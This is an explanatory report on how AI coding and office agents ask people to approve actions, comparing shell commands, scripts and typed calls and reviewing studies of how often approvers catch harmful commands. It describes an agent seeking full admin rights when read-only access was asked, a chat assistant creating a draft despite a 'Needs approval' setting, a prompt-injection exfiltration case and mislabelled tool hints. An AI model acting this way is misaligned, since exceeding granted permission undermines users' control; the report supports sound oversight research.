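# Human Approval of Agent Actions: Scripts, Shell Commands and Typed Tool Calls Compared

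## What a person approving an agent's action has to judge

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that finds requests for action in the text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next step. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, similarly define agents as systems that combine language models with other components to call and run external tools. A tool can be almost anything a program can operate, such as a file search, a mail account, a payment service or a server's command line.

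Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, many agents stop before some of them and ask a person to allow or refuse the action. That person is the approver, and what the approver sees, including the choices offered, is the approval request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens in programming. The agent pauses midway through a task to ask permission to run a command or modify the code, and the developer approves or rejects the request. Office work can follow the same pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one imaginary day, as it organized an inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finalized their travel plans. One group was told that they would allow or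 deny each action.

Agents mostly ask for approval of actions that might change something. Anthropic, for example, lets its coding agent, Claude Code, use a fixed list of tools without asking, such as those for reading files and searching text, because these tools cannot modify anything.

Approving an action is also different from checking the agent's finished work. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 105 reported that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also reported that they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers may overstate how careful they are, but these results give little reason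 to think that those who review code carefully will also review actions carefully.

### One request in three forms

An agent can ask a person to approve several kinds of action, including shell commands, scripts and typed calls. A shell command is one line of text run by the shell, the operating system's command interpreter, and it may chain several programs. A script is a program of several lines that the agent writes and asks to run as one action. A typed call, or structured tool call, is a request to one predefined function with named arguments of fixed types. The agent picks a function that a developer has already written and fills in the values, rather than writing a program.

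Suppose a company makes two backups every night at two o'clock: a copy of its database, in a file ending in `.dump`, and a compressed archive of its documents, in a file ending in `.gz`. The disk is filling up. At three in the afternoon someone asks an agent to delete the backups older than 30 days. The agent might propose this shell command:

```
find /backups -mtime +30 -name '*.gz' -o -name '*.dump' -delete
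```

`find` searches a directory tree and evaluates an expression on each file it reaches (GNU, 2024). The expression here contains a test of the file's age, two tests of its name and an instruction to delete it.

Or the agent might write a script, here in the programming language Python:

```python
import time
from pathlib import Path

BACKUP_DIR = Path("/backups")
RETENTION_DAYS = 30
SUFFIXES = {".gz", ".dump"}

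def cutoff(age):
    return time.time() - age * 60 * 60

def old_backups(folder, limit):
    for path in sorted(folder.rglob("*")):
        if path.is_file() and path.suffix in SUFFIXES:
            if path.stat().st_mtime < limit:
                yield path

removed = 0
for path in old_backups(BACKUP_DIR, cutoff(RETENTION_DAYS)):
    path.unlink()
    removed += 1

print(f"Removed {removed} backups older than {RETENTION_DAYS} days")
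```

Or, if the company's backup software offers a suitable function, the agent might make a typed call:

```
delete_backups(location="/backups", retention_policy="rp-7f3a")
```

The second argument is the identifier of a retention policy, a stored rule about how long to keep backups.

Each of these looks like a reasonable way to do what the user asked, but each also deletes recent backups. The shell command deletes every `.dump` file, including last night's, and leaves all the `.gz` archives, even the old ones. The script deletes both kinds of file once they are more than 30 hours old, and so does the typed call, because policy rp-7f3a keeps backups for 30 hours. Last night's files are 13 hours old and the previous night's are 37 hours old, so the script and the typed call leave the company with only last night's backups. The shell command leaves it with no copy of its database. If a fault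 has been corrupting the database since the weekend, all three delete the last sound copy.

### Mechanism, consequence and intention

For each request, an approver has to work out what will run (the mechanism), what it will change (the consequence), and whether the user wanted that change. For example, "Evaluate this expression on every file under /backups" describes a mechanism, and the consequence is that the company no longer has a copy of its database. People can understand the mechanism and still miss the consequence, which is what causes harm.

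The displayed text is most useful for judging what will run. A shell command or script is exactly what the computer will execute, so an approver who knows the language can, in principle, tell what it will do, unless it calls another program whose code isn't shown. A typed call shows a function's name and arguments but not the code that does the work. This is only a limited handicap, because the function behaves the same way every time. An approver can learn once what `delete_backups` does, but has to read each new script afresh.

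The text shows only part of what the action will change, and how much it shows depends on the form. The command and the script both contain the rule that selects files for deletion, though which files meet that rule depends on what is in the directory. A skilled and patient approver could work out from the lines above that recent backups are in danger. Even a skilled approver could not work this out from the typed call, because the figure of 30 hours is in a record stored somewhere else. The call would look exactly the same if the policy kept backups for 30 days. Such an argument is opaque, meaning that nobody can tell its effect from what is on the screen.

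Opaque arguments also occur outside server administration. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user permits the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The action is wrong because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier. The paper calls this a cumulative violation and contrasts it with a local one, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which an approver can recognise from the proposed call and its arguments.

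An approver has to judge whether the user wanted the change, but cannot tell this from the text of the action alone, whether it is a script, a shell command or a typed tool call. An approver who is also the user has to remember what they wanted, perhaps an hour after giving the instruction. A colleague or security reviewer has to learn it from the approval request, and has to guess if the request shows only the action.

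An agent can have permission to do something the user didn't intend. The agent in the example may be allowed to delete files in `/backups`, but the user didn't tell it to delete last night's. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that participants' decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment it ran in. They conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do.

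Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case. An employee asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An approver who knew exactly what that role does might still approve it if they had forgotten that the request was for read-only access.

An action with severe consequences can also be one the user wants. Anthropic graded real sessions for harm on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, with 0 for a fully reversible change to local files and 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Users sometimes do ask for such a deletion, so anyone counting the harmful actions an approver stops must first decide which actions are harmful. A drastic deletion that the user knowingly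 ordered is not one of them.

### Catch rate, false blocks and sensitivity

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that approvers refuse, and the miss rate is the share they let through. In one test by Anthropic, the catch rate was 13.6%, which is probably very poor. But a catch rate alone doesn't show how well approvers judge actions, because anyone could reach 100% by refusing every action.

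A false block is the refusal of a harmless action, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that approvers refuse. Take 100 invented requests, of which 20 are harmful and 80 harmless, and give them to three different approvers:

| Approver | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Catch rate | False-block rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 100% | 20 |
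| Allows everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Reads and judges | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 90% | 30% | 74 |

Neither catch rate nor the number of correct decisions is a good measure of an approver on its own. The approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, but the agent can't do anything that needs approval, such as deleting old backups. Because most of the requests are harmless, the approver who allows everything without reading scores 80 on correct decisions, while the one who reads and judges scores 74.

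Hossain and colleagues guard against this in their experiment by reporting approvals of harmless actions alongside approvals of harmful ones. Between their plainest display and their fullest, approvals of harmful actions fell from 66 to 29 out of 120, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10 to 17 out of 120. Some of the improvement could therefore come from general caution rather than better judgment.

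Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of separating a person's caution from their ability to tell two kinds of cases apart. It applies wherever someone must sort cases into two kinds, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses. For approvals, the theory assumes that each request seems more or less suspicious to the approver, who refuses it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Harmful requests seem more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so an approver who lowers the threshold blocks more of both. The approver can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones only by getting better at telling them apart, which means reducing the overlap.

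The measure of this ability is called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve of the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of one half gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. For the approver in the table who reads and judges, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so

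d′ = 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.806, or about 1.81.

This d′ means that the average harmful request seems about 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious to this approver than the average harmless one. (WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gets 1.81 from the same two rates but reverses the signs of z and the order of subtraction.) An approver with a catch rate of 70% and a false-block rate of 10% also has a d′ of 1.81. The two are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and differ only in how readily they refuse. For the approvers who refuse everything or allow everything, z is infinite and the subtraction is undefined, but most researchers set d′ to 0 in both cases, the value for someone who cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

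When an approver lets more bad actions through, the right remedy depends on whether they have become less able to spot them or less ready to reject them. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to reject items rather than less able to see faults. Remedies meant to help them see faults would then fail. The same could be true of an approver who lets more through in the afternoon than in the morning, in which case clearer wording in the request might do little good.

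d′ is independent of the approver's readiness to refuse only if suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both harmful and harmless actions. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful, and testing it requires approvers to rate their suspicion on a scale rather than just answer yes or no. The spreads may well differ for agents' actions, because a few harmful requests are obvious and others look entirely harmless. d′ can also fail in small tests. If an approver refuses all of ten harmful actions and some of the harmless ones, z of the catch rate is infinite and d′ has no usable value. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

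The typed call in the backup example is an extreme case. The approver sees `delete_backups` with policy rp-7f3a whether the policy keeps 30 days of backups or 30 hours. Approvers who see this call many times, with only the displayed text to go on, will refuse harmful and harmless calls equally often, on average, so their d′ will be zero however carefully they read. They can catch more harmful calls only by refusing more harmless ones too.

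## What current agent tools show before an action runs

Some products now run most actions without asking the user for approval. In Claude Code, sessions in a terminal or in VS Code normally start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* advises against relying on auto mode instead of human review for sensitive operations. Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access only if the user switches to Manual mode, which was the starting mode in earlier versions.

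Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on a sandbox, which is a set of operating system limits on what a program can reach. Under the usual preset, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. If the user started Codex in a project folder, it therefore asks before running the `find` command from the backup example, because `/backups` is outside that folder. If the user started Codex in `/backups` under the same preset, it runs the command without asking. OpenAI recommends a read-only setting for folders without version control, which would probably include `/backups`.

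In Microsoft's editor VS Code, GitHub Copilot shows confirmation dialogs when the settings require them (Microsoft, *Explore Agentic Development*). In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems could pause for a person's approval. The catalogue is based on public documents such as manuals and incident reports. One researcher classified most of the entries, and a colleague checked samples. Michael and Roesner tried five products themselves in May and June 2026, using new accounts and repeating the same tasks under each permission setting.

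The table's entries for Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) come from Wang and colleagues. The ChatGPT entries combine the two studies.

| Product | When it asks | What the request shows | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Before most file edits, shell commands and network use | For a command, a short description and the command; for an edit, the lines that would change | Allow once; allow and stop asking; sometimes, switch to auto mode; refuse |
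| Codex, usual preset | Before edits outside the working folder, network use and some typed calls | The wider access the agent needs, sometimes with a reason taken from a rule | Allow once or add a standing permission; refuse |
| Copilot in VS Code | Where the settings require it | The action, with its arguments in a part of the dialog that the user expands | Allow once; skip; wider approvals from a menu |
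| Cursor | Before shell commands; by default, file edits go ahead | Under an administrator's policy, a summary with detail on demand | Administrators can set actions to allow, warn, require a further check or deny |
| Gemini CLI | In restricted mode, before every action | For wider permissions, the command and an explanation of the risk | Grant or refuse the wider permission |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that a permission setting covers | For calls to outside services, a question with no context | Allow or deny |

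Wang and colleagues' finding that none of the 21 systems automatically checked actions against the user's request is now out of date. They took this as a sign that makers had learned to rely on people. By default, Claude Code's classifier now blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* labelled auto mode a research preview. Codex offers a similar automatic reviewer, but users have to turn it on.

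### Shell commands

Anthropic's example of a Claude Code approval request is for a command that runs a project's tests. The request shows the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), a description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. It also includes a notice that the command requires approval, and the user picks one of four answers. The agent writes the description, which may be wrong.

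For the backup task, the same layout would show the whole `find` line, perhaps under the description "Delete backups older than 30 days". An approver unfamiliar with `find` could judge the action only by that description, which matches the user's instruction but not the command.

Wang and colleagues say that most approval requests in production consist of a raw command on a single line, and they call this the case "where information is shallowest". That seems too harsh, because ChatGPT, by their own account, shows less when it calls an outside service, and a skilled reader can learn a good deal from a raw command. But they are surely right that people without technical training can't judge one. Their claim about "most" requests is based on how makers describe their products, not on a count of the requests users receive.

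A chained command can put a dangerous step after a harmless one. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, which records some files for version control and then tries to delete everything on the computer. Codex splits this line and checks each part against the user's permissions, so a standing permission for `git add` doesn't authorize the deletion. Codex splits only simple chains, and it treats the whole line as one command if it contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection of output to a file.

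Claude Code splits commands at line breaks and the usual joining symbols. When it applies rules that block an action or require approval, it also checks commands nested inside loops and substitutions. According to an older Microsoft guide, *Use tools in chat*, VS Code likewise runs a chained command without asking only if every part has permission.

All this splitting helps the software decide whether to ask for approval. It doesn't by itself make the request easier to read, because the approver may still see one long line. Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully analyse a command, and in Manual mode it always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters. The approver therefore receives the commands the software couldn't fully analyse, which are likely to be among the hardest for a person to understand too.

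The `find` command in the backup example would also require approval every time in Manual mode. Claude Code normally runs `find` without asking, but `-delete` triggers a request even if the user has given `find` a general permission. A permission for this exact line wouldn't prevent the request either, because Claude Code treats its asterisks as wildcards. Anthropic advises users to approve such a command each time or to write a small program that approves it for them.

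### File edits, plans and scripts

For a file edit, Claude Code shows a diff of the lines that the edit would add and remove. It can do this because it has both the old and new text before it writes anything. The diff therefore shows the change itself, which the text of a shell command doesn't. But the diff doesn't show what the file will do when it runs.

Wang and colleagues single out plans as the other case that gets a rich display. Devin, a programming agent, presents a plan for approval and later the finished code changes for review. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project without editing its source code and then asks whether to proceed. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode carry it out, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

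Wang and colleagues point out that these fuller displays accompany rarer kinds of request, while everyday commands get one line. Even an easily read plan can omit important details. "Delete the backups older than 30 days" is a correct plan for all three actions in the backup example, yet each action destroys recent backups. An approver who accepts that plan and lets auto mode carry it out may never see the faulty line.

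How much of a script the approval request shows depends on how the agent runs it. If the agent puts the code inside a shell command, the request contains all of it. The agent can also save the code in a file and then ask to run `python cleanup.py`. That request shows only the file name, an opaque argument like the policy identifier in the typed call, and the code appears only in the earlier request to create the file, if there was one.

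An agent may be able to create a script without an approval request. Claude Code has a mode that automatically accepts file edits in the working folder, for users who prefer to review changes afterwards. An approver using this mode could see a request to run `python cleanup.py` without having seen the code. Under Codex's usual preset, the agent can write and run the script without any approval request, as long as the script stays within the sandbox.

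Claude Code's rules against reading or editing particular files don't close this gap. They cover the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. To cover such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits every process however the command is written.

### Typed calls and tool hints

VS Code hides a typed call's input parameters (the argument names and values) until the user expands the confirmation dialog, which Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells users to do. An approver who doesn't expand it has little more than the function's name to judge by.

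In Claude Code, the label on a request can differ from the tool's real name. For example, the dialog may say "Stop Task" for a tool named `TaskStop`. The difference is harmless here, but rules for the tool must use its real name. Anthropic directs users who want to see the exact argument names and values to a setting that shows more detail.

Many typed calls go to tools written by someone other than the agent's maker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting these tools to agents. A server offers functions, and a client, such as Claude Code or Codex, lets the agent call them. The server can attach hints to a function, including labels that mark it as read-only or destructive. A client can use the hints to decide which calls need a person's approval.

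Under the protocol's specification, clients should not trust hints from unknown servers. A server's developer writes its hints, and a hint doesn't restrict what the function does. A malicious developer could label a function that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relied on the label might run it without asking for approval. An honest developer can also mislabel a function, for example by calling it read-only because it just refreshes a report, overlooking that it also overwrites the previous one.

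Wrongly labelling a function read-only is riskier than wrongly labelling it destructive, because it can remove a needed approval request rather than add an unnecessary one. Codex partly accounts for this by always requiring approval for a call to a function labelled destructive, even if the server also labels that function read-only, according to OpenAI. It can also ask about calls whose labels indicate side effects. Neither rule helps if a server's author omits the labels, so a client needs another rule for unlabelled functions.

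Even an accurate hint describes the function, not the particular call. It would label every `delete_backups` call destructive, so a client can use it to determine when to ask for approval, but it doesn't help the approver decide whether to grant it.

Chat products also make typed calls, for example to a user's email account. When Michael and Roesner connected ChatGPT's chat mode to services such as Gmail, it required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked".

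With "Needs approval" selected, however, Claude created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their instruction. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log supports the main finding, since it recorded the call as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably assume that nothing has happened if no request appears.

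### The choices offered

Nearly every request lets the approver allow the action once or refuse it. VS Code labels these options "Allow Once" and "Skip". Many products add an option that also covers later actions, which requires the approver to judge commands they haven't yet seen. The wording and duration of these broader permissions are part of the display.

Claude Code's approval prompt for `npm test` includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test \*", where the asterisk stands for anything that might follow. This kind of permission is permanent within the project for shell commands but ends with the session for file edits. Claude Code offers these longer-lasting options only when the prompt can display everything they would allow. This rule seems worth copying in other tools, although an approver who sees a pattern may not realize how much it covers.

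Codex may suggest a pattern for a standing permission, and OpenAI tells users to check it carefully before accepting. An unofficial guide hosted by Mintlify also lists an option to approve identical actions for the rest of the session, and separate options to decline one action or cancel the agent's whole turn. In VS Code, a menu lets the user choose how specific an approval is and how long it lasts, down to one exact command in the current session. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes a setting that turns off approval requests in every project, with a warning when the user first enables it.

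Sometimes the approver should allow a slightly different action from the one proposed. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the approver change a call's arguments before it runs. VS Code used to allow this too, but in current Copilot sessions the approver can't edit the arguments of an ordinary tool call or a terminal command. They have to reject the action and tell the agent what to change.

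Claude Code lets the approver attach a comment to "Yes" or "No". The agent receives a comment on "No" as the reason for the refusal and continues from there, but it receives a comment on "Yes" only after the action has run. If the action deleted database copies, an approver who picked "Yes" and typed "but keep last night's database copy" would lose that copy before the agent received the comment. The safe answer is "No" with the same comment, though few people would guess this from the prompt's wording.

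An approver may also want to take a permission back. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder, including permission to delete files. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it if the user returned to it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove the permission permanently only by restricting the app through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling it.

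## How often people stop a harmful command

An approval request protects the user only if the approver refuses harmful actions. Two large sets of results from August 2026 differ widely on how often people refuse dangerous shell commands. Testers in an Anthropic trial refused about one in seven, while players of a browser game refused about two in three.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to do a coding study in an environment set up for it rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

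Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% Wilson confidence interval: 11.6% to 15.8%). The interval accounts only for sampling error. A bigger uncertainty is whether people at work behave like these testers.

Anthropic also ran its auto-mode classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

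| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review is a poor backup for a classifier if people tend to miss the same commands it does. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the same testers had checked the commands it allowed, they and the classifier together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

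Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Habituation, the fall in attention to a request that someone has seen many times, is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one. People who approve quickly also get through more requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the drop could come from differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

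Anthropic does not report the testers' false-block rate, so their sensitivity, d′, cannot be calculated. In real use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was 0.78, which is low. If they refused one harmless command in a thousand, their d′ was 1.99, higher than that of the earlier example's approver, who read and judged each request. If they refused harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, their d′ was zero. The trial therefore shows that testers rarely refused commands, but not whether they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

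Anthropic also had an interest in the study's results, which it published in the announcement that made its classifier the default. It gives neither the list of commands nor the classifier's false-block rate in the trial. It calls the participants professional testers in the text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. The difference could matter, because some professional testers seldom use a shell.

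Real sessions offer some support for the finding that approvers let serious harm through. Anthropic graded the severity of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures leave out harmful actions that users refused, so they aren't miss rates. Users also chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

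### A browser game with many harmful commands

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the higher catch rate, which comes from a game on a software development blog. The player has 60 seconds to allow or deny a coding agent's commands. The player loses points for mistakes, and each one freezes the game for a couple of seconds.

The results cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per play. About 34% of the commands were harmful, so a typical play contained three or four harmful commands. The average player missed about one in three of these. About 35% of players caught every harmful command, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Another 7% approved everything.

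How often players missed a command depended heavily on its type:

| Type of harmful command | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Planting a job that the computer will run on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a malicious package whose name resembles a popular one | 33.4% |
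| Reading outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more often than any other harmful command. The command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists as "analyze". In the game, that script sent its output to an outside server, and the player could see this in the agent's log just above the request. The game had three commands of this kind, and players approved them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

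Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes the output of an earlier build, which the next build will recreate. They refused `npm run analyze`, a script that sent data to a stranger, only 35% of the time. Many were probably reacting to how a command looked, since `rm -rf` has a worse reputation than `npm run`. They also refused two other harmless commands, a change to the company's own package server (59% of the time) and a command that frees a network port (43%). These are examples of harmless commands that players often blocked, so the average rate for harmless commands was probably lower.

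For some commands, the right answer depends on the user. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the user's shell settings, 45.9% of the time. The game counts approval as a miss because some developers keep secret keys in that file, but approving the command is harmless for those who don't.

The players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The same person could play repeatedly and learn the commands. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, from scalex.dev, reports that a few people also sent invented scores straight to the game's server, though so few would hardly affect the averages. The time limit and the warning matter more, because having only a minute probably made players careless, while knowing that some commands were dangerous made them suspicious.

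In the one-minute game, miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. scalex.dev treats the rise as a sign of fatigue, but notes that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. The game is too short to distinguish fatigue from rushing.

### Rare targets

Likely explanations for the large gap between the two catch rates are how often harmful commands appeared, whether people expected them, and what people had to lose. The commands themselves don't explain it. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, and players caught 88% of the commands in the game's closest category, obvious destruction, so the gap is even wider for similar commands than it is overall.

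About a third of the commands in the game were harmful, but Anthropic's testers each faced only one dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary requests. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern they call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in cluttered pictures. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

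The effect also appears in real work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their daily work than in that session.

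People can miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who often sees suspicious deletions might likewise miss an unusual way of copying out a password.

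One cause of the low-prevalence effect is a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. As targets become rarer, people report a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also finish sooner and look at fewer objects in each image. In approvals, this would mean that people who rarely see a harmful command become less inclined to suspect one.

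Signal detection theory can show how much a change of threshold could do on its own. Suppose an approver has the d′ of 1.81 from the earlier example and wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the best threshold is

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

measured in standard deviations of suspicion above the average harmless request:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Threshold | Catch rate | False-block rate |
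|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, as in the game | 1.27 | 70% | 10% |
| 2%, or one in 50 | 3.06 | 11% | 0.1% |

With the same d′ in both rows, the catch rate falls from 70% to 11%. These figures are close to the results of the game and the trial, so the rarity of harmful requests could in principle account for most of the gap. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured d′ for either group, and the calculation assumes that approvers know how rare harmful requests are and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. If rarity does explain the gap, Anthropic's testers should have refused almost no harmless commands, so their false-block rate would be a partial check.

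A change of threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets, even in visual search. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Someone approving a long run of safe commands could miss a harmful one for the same reason.

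The effect may also be weaker for approvals, because searching a cluttered picture for a knife is different from working out what a line of text will do. However, like a baggage image, an approval request stays on the screen until the person decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such images with the brief signals in older vigilance experiments.

The effect doesn't always appear, either. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices were no more likely to miss a target when targets were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. This weakens any explanation of Anthropic's trial that relies on rarity alone, because a clearly dangerous command should also be easy to spot for anyone who reads it and knows the shell.

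If rarity is a major reason people miss harmful commands, some obvious remedies may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. A forced delay before the "Allow" button becomes active might therefore help approvers less than its designer expects.

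### Warning and stakes

The game's players knew that some commands would be dangerous and that their task was to find them. Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and the approval requests interrupted their work. People who are busy with one task can miss something surprising in plain sight. In an experiment recounted by Wolfe (2022), people counted the passes between players in a video while someone in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game. About half didn't report the gorilla. Some of Anthropic's testers may have clicked "Yes" without taking in the command.

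General awareness of the risks may not have the same effect as a specific warning. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or of worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness may not be the cause, since developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions this way.

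The testers also had little to lose, whereas the game's players at least lost points and time. The files weren't the testers' own, and someone who saw the command might reasonably have thought that deleting everything in a test environment would harm nobody.

In the calculation above, high stakes can offset the rarity of harmful commands. An approver who considered missing one 25 times as bad as a false block would still catch about 70% of them when only 2% of requests were harmful. Experiments on visual search suggest that real people adjust less to the stakes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also helped, but that rarity had more influence when the two conflicted.

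Real users might do better or worse than the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. They should be more careful than the testers because their own files are at risk. But they probably see clearly dangerous commands less than once a session, and they have their own work to finish, which could make them less careful.

Neither study tested these explanations directly. In visual search, researchers vary how often a target appears while keeping the task the same, but neither Anthropic nor scalex.dev did this with commands. The trial and the game differed in the frequency of harmful commands, the warning given, the stakes, the people and the time pressure, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

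### Requests other than shell commands

Because the trial and the game both used shell commands, neither shows whether people would catch more harm in a script or a typed call. Two smaller studies used other kinds of request:

| Study | What people approved | What they were doing | Share harmful | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands | A coding task | One command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
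| scalex.dev | Shell commands | Looking for threats against the clock | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest display | Short descriptions of actions | Reviewing an agent's actions | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, group that approved every action | Plain-language descriptions | Supervising a simulated assistant | 39% | 60% | 6% |

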